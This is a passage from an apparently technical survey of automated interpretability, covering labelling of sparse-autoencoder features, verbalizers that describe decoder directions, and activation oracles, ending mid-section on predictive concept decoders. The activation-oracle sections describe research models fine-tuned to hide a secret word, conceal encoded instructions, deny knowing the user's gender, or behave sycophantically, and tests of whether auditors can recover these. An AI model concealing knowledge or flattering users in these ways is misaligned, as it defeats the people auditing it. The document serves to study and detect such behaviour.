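*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting the explainer run experiments. GPT-5 proposes four possible explanations from a feature's ten strongest passages. For each one, it writes a new passage that should activate the feature, and the system measures how strongly the feature responds. GPT-5 then accepts the explanation, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it and tries another passage. This repeats until GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every explanation or reached a limit on the number of rounds. If it accepts several explanations,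 the final label includes them all.

The Neuronpedia baseline labelled one Qwen3-4B feature as English negative contractions with "n't". The feature did not respond when SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", so SAGE's final label covered only "can't". For a feature about locks in computer code, SAGE checked that sentences about door locks did not activate it.

SAGE's labels were much better than the baseline's for writing new text that activates a feature, scoring 0.67 against 0.12 in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B. The gains in predicting activations on existing text were smaller, and there was none in one of the twelve layers tested. However, Han and colleagues sampled only ten features per layer, and the first measure tests something close to what SAGE does when searching for a label.

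### One label for many features

A label can describe a feature accurately without distinguishing it from other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features from two language models that human experts had labelled. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" was given to 101 features. The experts noted that some of these features were active in algebra and others in scientific writing or code, so they were not interchangeable. On average, knowing a label left as much uncertainty about which feature it described as a choice among about seven equally likely features.

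Detection scoring cannot reveal this problem because it tests each feature separately. Two features that share a label and activate on the same test passages get the same score. McCann instead proposes discrimination scoring, which compares a feature with similar ones. The judge reads one passage that activates only the first feature and one that activates only the second, and should find that the first feature's label fits the first passage better. A label that fits both equally well scores about 0.5. Discrimination scoring could take around 32 times as many judgements as detection, and McCann does not report results from it.

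The 82.1% figure probably exaggerates the problem for any single SAE. The features come from two models and many layers, and more than half of the repeated labels occur in at least two layers. Someone who wants to use a feature will usually know its layer. The collection also has unusually many features for singular and plural grammar. McCann expects labels written by language models to be even more repetitive, but has not measured this.

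### High scores for other reasons

Heap and colleagues found high scores for scrambled networks, and partly random SAEs also score high. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs with parts fixed at random values, such as the feature directions or the encoder. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

Chen found that the way a test is constructed can also reveal the correct answers. In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for GPT-2 small, the reconstructed items averaged 1.9 marked tokens in activating passages and 3.6 in the others. Chen wrote a rule that ignores both the label and the text. Given the number of marks in the non-activating passages, it rejects any passage with that number. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language model judges.

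The judges do not seem to have relied on this shortcut. When Chen matched the marks between the two groups, the rule's score fell to chance, but the one original judge that Chen could rerun scored almost the same as before. The result therefore doesn't show that published rankings of SAEs are wrong. However, a score of 0.84 on these tests is weak evidence for a label unless one also knows what a judge could score without reading the label.

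Scores also depend on the text corpus, the examples sampled from it, the explainer and the wording of the prompt. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), these choices together caused more variation than the SAE's architecture did. Small score differences between SAEs evaluated with different pipelines are therefore hard to interpret.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to letting language models both write and grade the labels, and they built a tool that gives people a larger role. It collects labels from three explainers and scores from three metrics, and shows where they disagree. A researcher then decides whether the problem lies in the SAE or the explainer. If a feature activates on unrelated passages, no label will describe it well, but a better prompt might help if the explainer missed a shared word ending. A classifier extends these decisions to features nobody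 has inspected. Three experts used the tool on a set of 16,384 features. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between explainers is only a rough guide, because explainers can share biases.

### Labels for what a feature does

Labels written from activating passages describe what triggers a feature, which may differ from its effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that activates on sentences about competition in business and finance. It makes words about war more likely. One needs both facts to see that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

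They propose two ways to describe the effect. VocabProj multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a language model writes a label from the 50 highest and 50 lowest. TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and uses the tokens whose scores change most. (Other methods skip such lists and have a language model describe the direction itself.)

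To test each label, a judge had to pick which of three sets of texts matched it. One set was generated with the labelled feature amplified, and the other two with random features amplified. For residual stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with labels from activating passages, 57% with VocabProj and 55% with TokenChange, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels from activating passages were usually better at predicting which inputs activate a feature, and labels that combined all three sources generally did best on both tests. The output-based methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, only work for features that words can express, which may exclude a feature for a token's position in the text.

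The output-based labels also helped to find inputs that activate supposedly dead features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated new inputs for Gemma 2 features that had no activating text on Neuronpedia, using the features' output tokens and labels. These inputs activated 62% of such features in the residual stream and 9% in MLP layers. Many "dead" features may therefore only lack the right input in the corpus.

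Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe features from weights, without using a corpus or a language model. They compare a feature's encoder weights with the token embeddings to see which tokens should activate it, and its decoder direction with the output matrix to see which tokens it promotes. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the promoted tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". They call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 are semantic when judged by the tokens they promote.

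To check that the promoted tokens reflect a real effect, Liu and Deng switched off semantic features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than switching off a non-semantic feature of matching size did in 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the layer. Liu and Deng argue that some features may have functions that a description of their content misses, such as influencing which tokens the next layer attends to. The figure of a quarter needs some caution because it depends on thresholds set at the median of one reference layer, and a feature for an abstract concept could fail the test if no small group of similar words expresses it.

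### Replacing the encoder with labels

If labels captured everything about when features activate, a language model could replace the SAE's encoder by reading the labels and predicting the feature strengths. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, tried this on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, using an SAE with 131,000 features, about 50 of which were active at any one token.

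Llama 3.1 8B read a passage and a feature's label, then judged whether the feature was active on the last token. It recognised 42% of the active features, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B recognised only 44%. Giving the 8B model each label's detection or fuzzing score raised its figure to almost 60%. The 8B model was right about inactive features 90% of the time, but a 10% error rate across 131,000 features produces about 13,000 false positives. Its predictions of how strongly a feature was active were also poor, with a correlation of about 0.2 at best.

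In preliminary experiments, completely replacing the encoder in this way destroyed almost all of the target model's performance. EleutherAI also tried an easier version where the judge only had to identify which features were active, and the SAE supplied their true strengths. Even then, missing a few of the strongest features could greatly change the model's predictions.

The labels worked better for strong features, which also matter most to the model. Using only the strongest 20% of the active features, with their true strengths, kept the added error within the same order of magnitude as the error from using all of them. Labels may therefore give a rough idea of what an activation contains, though they are far too imprecise to compute with. Newer language models might do better than Llama, but EleutherAI estimated that they would need to be right about at least 99.9% of inactive features,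 which means making a hundredth as many false positives.

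## Generating a label from a feature's direction

Labelling features from examples requires running the target model over millions of tokens, and repeating this for every new SAE. Each feature's decoder direction, which is part of the trained SAE, is another source of information about the feature. This direction is a vector in the same space as the target model's activations, so one can inject it into a language model and prompt the model to describe what it means.

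### Untrained methods

A model can sometimes describe a vector without being trained to do so. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) takes an activation from one prompt and inserts it into a different prompt meant to bring out its content. For instance, when the activation is placed at X in "The capital of X is", the continuation shows whether the model can get a country's capital from it. One experiment took the activation at the last word of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers, and the model described it first as Great Britain, then as the Great Depression, and finally as Alexander the Great.

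Nothing else from the original prompt can reach the description, but the model may add knowledge of its own as it writes. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, a similar method, estimate how much each word owes to the activation. If the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained only the mountain. Their score for a word is

*p*(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − *p*(word | prompt, earlier words)

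Suppose injecting the activation raises the probability of "Everest" from 1% to 80%, but the probability of "attraction" only from 85% to 88%. Their scores are the increases, 0.79 and 0.03, so "attraction" is mostly predictable from the words before it.

Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, applied this approach to decoder directions. They asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and put the direction in place of X. The explanations depended heavily on the length of the injected vector, contradicting each other when it was too short and becoming generic when it was too long. Because the best length varied between features, they generated 32 explanations per feature at different lengths. According to a judge model, these agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for about 51% of features, or 54% when the researchers kept only the three explanations that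 automatic measures ranked highest.

They also checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. By a lenient standard, only the new explanation was right in 33 cases and only the Neuronpedia label in 9. By a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. The Neuronpedia labels were a weak comparison because GPT-3.5 had written them from a few examples. The method had trouble with features that respond to spelling. For a feature that responds to words starting with "Char", the model wrote about giving gifts, apparently because of "charity". Asking the model to repeat X instead of defining X helped somewhat.

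Bad explanations from these methods can be as fluent as good ones. Gong, Huang and Wang warn in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) that familiar word associations can override the injected vector.

### SAEVerbalizer

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model to label decoder directions. The prompt is the same for every feature. It tells the model to expect an intervention in its hidden states and ends with "The target concept is:". The model gets no example texts, so the direction is its only information about the feature.

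The model processes this prompt as usual up to the layer whose activations the SAE reconstructs. There, the method adds the direction to the activations at the last four tokens:

*h* → *h* + *α* · *n* · *v* / |*v*|

Here *h* is the activation at one of the four tokens, *v* is the decoder direction, and *n* is the average length of the four activations. The factor *α*, which defaults to 0.2, sets the length of the added vector relative to the activations, as in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' steering rule. The later layers process the result, and the model generates a label of up to 15 tokens.

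Fine-tuning changes only the layers after the injection point, training them to assign a high probability to the feature's Neuronpedia label. The earlier layers stay unchanged because they run before the direction is injected, and changing them would alter the activation space in which the SAE defined that direction.

Many of those labels are poor. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the most strongly activating texts shared no clear pattern. The label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct label. They therefore had a judge model rate how consistent each feature's texts were and how specific its label was, both out of 5, and check which texts the label fitted. To qualify for training, a feature needed at least 4 on both ratings and a label that fitted at least 87.5%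 of the texts. A stricter "gold" standard required 5 on both ratings.

### Agreement with reference labels

The researchers tested the verbalizer on features it had not seen in training, taken from the same dictionary. Another judge compared each generated label with the one on Neuronpedia. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 3 27B matched 1.6% of the labels for 1,000 features that met the training standard and 1.2% for 1,000 gold features. After fine-tuning on 48,000 labels at layer 16, it matched 52.3% and 56.1%, respectively.

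A third test set contained 200 gold features from the start of the dictionary, which tend to be more general because the SAE is a Matryoshka SAE. Agreement on these features rose from 2.5% to 80.5%, and it reached 74.0% with only 1,500 training labels.

Agreement was higher for larger models and generally fell at later layers. The table shows the earliest and latest layers tested in each model, with 12,000 training labels for each:

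| Model | Layer | Training standard | Gold | Gold, start of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 19.6% | 14.6% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 32.9% | 35.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29 | 11.2% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53 | 24.5% | 20.2% | 46.0% |

A direction injected late passes through fewer layers before the model produces a label, which may explain the decline. However, each layer has its own SAE, and later layers' features may be harder to describe. Meng and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

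Injection strength mattered much less than it had for Kharlapenko and colleagues. Values of *α* from 0.1 to 1 gave similar results, although the researchers trained a separate verbalizer for each value, so each could adapt to the strength used in its training. The 27B verbalizer also worked on a second dictionary and, through a learned linear map, on features from the smaller models.

These percentages measure how often the judge accepted a label as matching the reference, not how often the label was correct. The judge accepts labels that are broader or narrower than the reference, or strongly associated with it, so "animals" could be accepted for a feature about dogs. All the test features had also passed the filter, which removes the ones that are hardest to label. But a verbalizer can also lose points for disagreeing with a poor reference. For a feature that always peaks on the word "forever",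 the verbalizer's label was "forever", which is more precise than Neuronpedia's "lasting, enduring, eternal states".

### Adding and reversing directions

Meng and colleagues also injected two directions at once, each at half the usual strength. Combining a feature labelled "love and enthusiasm" with one labelled "coffee and its contexts" produced "love of coffee". Combining a feature for river names with one for overflowing produced "river overflow". A verbalizer that had only memorised a label for each direction would have no obvious way to produce these combinations. However, these are selected examples, and Meng and colleagues do not report how often combining features works.

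Reversing a direction did not produce the opposite concept. Two features labelled "lessons learned" and "lessons" both became "lesson plan", even though their directions were almost at right angles (a cosine similarity of 0.09). Two features for recent events both became "dates and years". Meng and colleagues take this as a sign that the verbalizer has learned how meaning changes with the sign of a direction. This interpretation is hard to check because the strength of an ordinary SAE feature is never negative, so no text activates the reversed feature and there is nothing to compare its label with.

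### SAEExplainer

SAEVerbalizer learns only to imitate existing labels. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts in much the same way, injecting the direction after the model's second layer and training on Neuronpedia labels, but then uses the target model's activations to improve the explainer.

For each of several thousand new features, the explainer writes six candidate labels. Another language model writes four texts to fit each label, and the label's score is the feature's highest activation on any of them. The label with the highest score is preferred. The rejected label is the best of those that score at least 15% lower, so the explainer has to learn from near misses as well as obvious failures. If the six scores were 40, 38, 30, 12, 0 and 0, the method would pair the labels that scored 40 and 30.

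Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

−ln *σ*( *β* [ ln( *p*(preferred) / *p*₀(preferred) ) − ln( *p*(rejected) / *p*₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here *p* is the probability that the explainer gives a label, *p*₀ is the same probability under a copy of the explainer saved before this round of training, *σ* maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and *β* is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred label becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. After one round, the improved explainer writes new candidate labels for a second round.

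One feature's first label was "HTML tags and their attributes", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature strongly. After the first round, the label named the opening tag of a table footnote, which also failed. After the second round, it named superscript tags, and every text written from it activated the feature strongly.

He and colleagues compared the final labels with example-based ones on 300 unseen features per layer. Generative accuracy is the share of texts written from a label that reach at least half of the feature's highest recorded activation. The input score is the share of features for which texts written to activate the feature do so more than neutral texts. The output score is Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test of how well a label describes a feature's effect on the output, where guessing gives 33%. For layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

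| Source of labels | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 33.9% | 49.0% | 69.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, from examples | 55.7% | 61.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5, from examples | 54.5% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4% | 68.0% | 76.0% |

SAEExplainer was also less likely to give different features similar labels. He et al. took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and checked how many had labels among the most similar 10%. The share was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's.

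The method trains for something close to generative accuracy, so the gain there is unsurprising. The reward also favours labels that mention strong triggers, even if the labels are too narrow. GPT-5 labelled one feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", and a text written from that label did not activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's label was about film titles containing "Hates", and a text listing three such titles raised the feature's activation to 12.4, about four times its recorded maximum. This shows that "Hates" is a strong trigger, but not that the feature responds only to film titles. When He and colleagues varied the number of candidate labels from two to ten, more candidates improved generative accuracy but lowered the output score. They suggest that selecting for high activation narrows the labels.

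### Whether a verbalizer can improve on its training labels

Meng and colleagues argue that example-based labels are superficial because they describe what a feature's activating texts have in common, not what the feature itself represents. Measuring how often a verbalizer agrees with those labels can't test this claim, because a verbalizer that found a better label could score lower than one that reproduced every existing label. A useful test has to compare both the example-based labels and the verbalizer's labels with the feature's behaviour.

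Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to generate labels for its own SAE features from their directions. The generated labels had an average simulation score of 0.451, slightly higher than the 0.433 for reference labels like those it was trained on. One reference label described a feature as technical terms about computation, but the feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The fine-tuned model correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts.

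The researchers also tested whether the explainer was just looking up similar features, by comparing it with a baseline that copied the label of the most similar direction in the training data. The baseline scored 58.5 out of 100 for similarity to the reference labels, compared with 76.2 for the explainer and 40.1 for an untrained model given its best result from five injection strengths. So the explainer does more than copy, although copying alone scores surprisingly well. When the researchers inspected 100 explanations that had scored zero, they attributed about 27% to clear errors by the explainer and about 44% to bad reference labels.

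Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, found a larger improvement with much less training. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which transforms each direction before injection:

*v* → *a* · *v* + *b*

The number *a* and the vector *b* are the same for every feature. In Llama-3.3-70B, 69.7% of the texts generated from the labels of an adapter with a small extra matrix activated the feature, compared with 50.0% for the original labels it was trained on. Each method had six attempts per feature, but repeating the same original label six times gains little. In a fairer comparison, adding five paraphrases of each original label raised the score to 60.4%. The adapter's labels were also better than the originals for recognising which existing texts activate a feature, though the two tied on that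 test with the 8B model and another set of SAEs.

Pepper and colleagues explain the improvement by comparing it to fitting a line through noisy points, where the line can be more accurate than the individual points. In the training data, 51 features shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet". For one of these features, which it had not seen, the adapter produced the label "Event listener and callback function definitions in code". Every text written from the new label activated the feature, compared with 2% of texts written from the original label.

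However, a lower training loss is weak evidence that a model has learned to read directions. In the 8B model, about 85% of the reduction in loss came from *b*, which mostly teaches the model what labels look like and contains no information about any particular feature.

Imitating Neuronpedia labels did not help He and colleagues' explainer in the same way. After imitation alone, its input score must have been below 48%, slightly worse than the labels themselves, because the first round of preference training raised it by about 20 points and the second took it to 68.0%. Most of the explainer's lead on that measure seems to come from the feedback, which an explainer working from examples could also use. SAGE already does something similar by having GPT-5 test and revise its own labels, but He and colleagues did not compare against it.

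The output score is somewhat better evidence that directions contain information missing from the examples, because the training reward depended only on which inputs activate a feature. SAEExplainer had the highest output score in five of the six layers tested. In the Llama layer discussed above, it led GPT-5 by six points, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.058).

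## Language models that answer questions about whole activations

The verbalizers described so far label one feature at a time, and an SAE always loses part of the activation it reconstructs. A verbalizer can instead receive the whole activation and answer a question about it, such as what persona the assistant has adopted. It can use information that an SAE would discard. However, this method has no intermediate list of named features, so nobody can trace the answer back to the activation.

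Patchscopes and SelfIE can answer questions about whole activations without training, but they are brittle. To address this, *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a copy of the target model to answer questions about the target's activations.

### How LatentQA builds its data

Training requires activations paired with correct descriptions, and nobody can write those descriptions by looking at the numbers. Pan and colleagues avoid the problem by deciding in advance what the activations should contain. They put an instruction before an ordinary user message, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", and the reply is "It be blue, matey". OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the instructions, turned them into conversations and wrote questions and answers about them. Some answers restate the instruction, and others state something that follows from it, such as that the pirate's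 goal is "To sail the Seven Seas". The dataset has 16,732 items, of which 4,670 give the model a goal, 3,359 a persona and 8,703 some information to use.

If the verbalizer always received the instruction's activations, it could learn to copy the word "pirate" from them. So for part of the data, it receives only the activations of the user's message, or of the message and the reply. The persona can still be recovered from these because attention has moved information from the instruction to the later tokens.

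### One item, from activation to loss

For the pirate item, Llama-3-8B-Instruct processes the instruction and the question about the sky. The researchers record its activations at layer 15, keeping only those for the tokens of "What color is the sky?". They insert these at the bottom of the verbalizer, so that almost all of its layers can process them, and add the question "How will the assistant speak?". The correct answer is "Like a pirate", and the loss is

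−ln *p*(Like) − ln *p*(a) − ln *p*(pirate)

where each probability depends on the activations, the question and the earlier words of the answer. Suppose each word is one token and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is then about 0.7 + 0.2 + 2.3 = 3.2. "Like a" is easy to guess from the question alone, so most of the loss comes from "pirate", which the verbalizer can predict reliably only by using the activations. Training adjusts a small add-on to the verbalizer and leaves the target model unchanged. If the probability of "pirate" rises to 0.6, the loss falls to about 1.4.

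Pan and colleagues tested the verbalizer on personas that were not in its training data. The verbalizer received only the activations of the user's messages, and GPT-4 used its answers to pick the persona from a list of 25. As a baseline, GPT-4 tried to identify the persona from the text of the full conversation, including the assistant's replies. The verbalizer was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on a varied list and by 18.7 points on a list of only scientists. In one conversation, the assistant was playing Claude Shannon and hinted at being a codebreaker, which fits Alan Turing equally well. GPT-4 could not tell the two apart from the text, but the verbalizer's answer pointed to Shannon.

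The verbalizer can also steer the target model. Given a question and a desired answer, one can compute what change in the activations would make that answer more likely, then adjust the target model's weights to produce that change. Pan and colleagues used this method to reduce stereotyped responses, which suggests that the verbalizer relies on at least some directions that affect the target model's behaviour.

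### Activation oracles

In the persona test, the name "Claude Shannon" appeared in the target model's input. For an audit, it would be more useful to recover something a model learned in training that appears nowhere in its input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to build a general-purpose verbalizer for such cases by making the training data much larger and more varied.

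They used about a million examples. Of these, 64,000 came from LatentQA and 336,000 came from seven classification datasets rewritten as yes/no questions. For instance, the oracle receives an activation from "The city of Paris is in Italy" and has to answer "Is this statement true?". The remaining 600,000 came from ordinary web pages and chats. For these, the oracle receives activations from one stretch of text and has to write the tokens just before or after it. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples.

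A prompt for the oracle might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each question mark is a placeholder for one activation. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each activation to the oracle's own activation at its placeholder, using the steering rule with *α* = 1. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the oracle's own activation, as LatentQA does, but the activations at the placeholders became up to 100,000 times longer during training. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only about 10 hours on one GPU.

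### Recovering a secret word

The best-known test uses 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The researchers prompt one of these models with "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", and it gives a harmless reply. They then inject its activations into the oracle and ask "What is the secret word in this text?". Neither the prompt nor the reply contains the word, and the oracle was not trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

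The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed encoded instructions that it was trained to conceal. The oracle recovered these in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. On a third task, the oracle identified the user's gender with about 97% accuracy from a model trained to deny knowing it. Having the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is", which requires no access to its internals, beat the oracle on one of the three tasks.

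Facts about fictional people were harder to recover. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, gave them only a name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food or sport. The open models' oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without training. It is unclear how much better an oracle could do, because the fine-tuned models scored over 80% on open questions but only about 55% on yes/no versions.

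The researchers also injected into the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on harmful advice. An auditing agent that read the oracle's descriptions scored 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the agent identified the topic, such as finance, but didn't notice that the advice was bad. Higher scores may not have been possible, since most of these models behaved normally on other topics.

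With the total held at 400,000 training examples, adding text prediction to the question and classification tasks made the data more varied and improved results on most measures. But the choice of activations can matter as much as the training. An oracle trained only on LatentQA's data found 4.4% of the secret words when given the activations for the whole prompt, and 21.6% when given only the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model has no correct answers to guide that choice.

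### What was wrong with the recipe

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the released oracles on safety-related tasks, and a judge model rated 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. The more specific answers were often made up. When asked to predict the result of an arithmetic problem before the target model had written it, the oracle kept answering "10" or "12", even when the result was −8369. The oracles could also have reached many of their correct answers by recovering nearby text.

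*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes part of this to the training data. LatentQA questions are often about details that are hard to retrieve from the activations, so training on them rewards guessing. They are also about the user's prompt, while researchers usually want to know about the model's reasoning. Predicting the next words of a web page has a similar weakness, because it mostly requires knowing the preceding text and reveals little about what the model was computing.

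They replaced the LatentQA questions with new ones about the target model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. For the text prediction task, they replaced web pages with the target model's own outputs. They also injected activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, drew them from many positions, and doubled the injection strength.

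Their benchmark, AObench, combines eleven kinds of test on a scale where guessing scores 0:

| Change to the original recipe | Effect on the AObench score |
|---|---|
| New questions about the model's reasoning | 0.244 to 0.310 |
| Text prediction on the model's own outputs | 0.244 to 0.274 |
| Activations from layer 22 instead of layer 18 | Gain of 0.025 |
| Activations from layers 21 to 25 | Gain of 0.05 |
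| Double injection strength | Small gain |
| All changes together | 0.244 to 0.435 |

The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. The score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and the stronger injection accounted for about six percentage points of that increase. The new questions seem to have made hallucinations more frequent at first, since an oracle that gives more details can get more of them wrong. Hallucinations also fell roughly in proportion to the number of positions supplied.

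Bauer and colleagues describe the capability gains as marginal and the usability gains as substantial. They designed both the recipe and the benchmark, and they warn that the language models grading open-ended answers are unreliable. Still, the ranking of the recipes was stable across training runs with different random seeds.

### How the question shapes the answer

Whether an oracle appears to work can depend on how the question is worded. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether someone who wants their car washed should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model almost always recommends walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. Jo took activations from 16 responses at the point where the model was writing this recommendation, so the oracle should easily have found it. Given the same activations each time, the oracle was right in 2 cases when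 asked "What answer is this model going to give?", in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?", and in 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?"

When a question lists the possible answers, the oracle picks one even if the activations contain nothing relevant. Jo asked it the walk-or-drive question with activations from prompts about unrelated topics, such as philosophy and recipes, and it answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases. A "drive" answer is therefore weak evidence about this model, though "walk" carries some information. Given activations from just before the model stated its recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, including 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it, but the samples are small and come from one problem.

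Answers to yes/no questions show a similar bias. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, meaning that a model adjusts its answer to please the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. But scoring cases by the relative probability of "Yes" gave an AUROC of 0.83, meaning that a random sycophantic case had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a random normal one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", with the options in both orders, and averages the results to correct for a bias towards the option named last.

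*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured how much a list of options helps oracles identify secret words. Scoring each of the 20 candidate words directly was more accurate than free text for all four oracles tested, and more than twice as accurate for one. In free text, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the correct answer. But the list has to contain the right word, and an auditor looking for an unknown problem may not have thought of it.

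The oracle's stated confidence doesn't help. In one example, it gave 100% confidence for both the correct answer, "blue", and a wrong answer. Repeating the question 20 times was more informative, since 75% of the samples gave the correct answer and only 10% gave the wrong one. Bauer and colleagues applied the same idea by keeping only secret words on which at least 80% of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases.

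An oracle's failure to report something is also hard to interpret. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an oracle trained on top of a secret-keeping model rarely recovers that model's secret word, even though an oracle built from the original model can.

### What an oracle gives up

If an SAE explanation includes a "Texas" feature, a researcher can look at other texts that activate it, or switch it off and see whether the model's answer changes. An oracle that outputs "Texas" provides no such component to examine. Karvonen and colleagues call the oracle approach "black-box interpretability" and acknowledge that it makes testing hypotheses about mechanisms or building on earlier findings harder.

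Access to the whole activation does not guarantee a better answer. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles could match simple linear probes but never clearly beat them, so a probe is the easier choice for a fixed question with labelled examples. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared methods for detecting behaviours such as sycophancy and lying in Qwen3.6-27B. A newer activation oracle had an average AUROC of 0.796, below the 0.828 of another language model that only read the conversation. A version of Qwen trained to answer questions about its own behaviour, with access to both the conversation and its own internal computation, reached 0.907.

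Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be most useful for open-ended questions, such as why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning. On that question, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation. With the last 50 activations, it scored 2.10, higher than Qwen3-8B scored from reading the full text.

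## Training a sparse encoder and a language model decoder together

A predictive concept decoder (PCD) puts a list of features between the target model's activations and the language model that answers questions about them. Anyone who doubts an answer can inspect the features used to produce it. Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce introduced the design in December 2025.

Steinhardt, a co-author, explains the reasoning in *Scalable end to end interpretability* (2025). A system that can predict a network's behaviour from its activations must have learned something about the network's internal structure, and it can be trained on huge amounts of unlabelled data. The bottleneck is meant to make some of what the system learns available to people. Steinhardt values sparse features because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition.

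### The encoder and the decoder

For each token, the encoder turns the activation *x* into a new vector *z*:

*z* = *E* · TopK(*W x* + *c*)

The matrix *W* has one row of weights for each of 32,768 features, and *c* has one bias for each, so *W x* + *c* is a list of 32,768 feature strengths. TopK keeps only the 16 largest. *E* contains one vector per feature, and *z* is the sum of the vectors for those 16 features, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

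This is almost the same calculation as in a TopK SAE. However, an SAE's output has to match *x*, while *z* only has to be useful to the decoder, so it may look nothing like the original activation. The encoder takes its input from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The decoder is a copy of the same model with a small trainable add-on. It receives one *z* per token at its lowest layer, followed by a question in ordinary text.

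The encoder never receives the question, so it has to produce one list of features that is useful for many different questions. If it did receive the question, it could work out the answer and use a single feature to pass on "yes" or "no", and the list would explain nothing. Anything the decoder learns about the target model on a particular input has to come through the features, because the decoder never receives the raw activation.

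The list is much smaller than the activations, but it can still be long. For 16 tokens, the encoder replaces 65,536 numbers with at most 256 active entries. A 50-token user message can produce 800 entries, although the same feature will often appear at several tokens.

### Learning from web text

Training begins with passages from web pages, each cut into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens. The target model processes the prefix and the middle. The encoder receives only the activations from the middle, and the decoder has to predict the suffix from the encoder's output. The loss is

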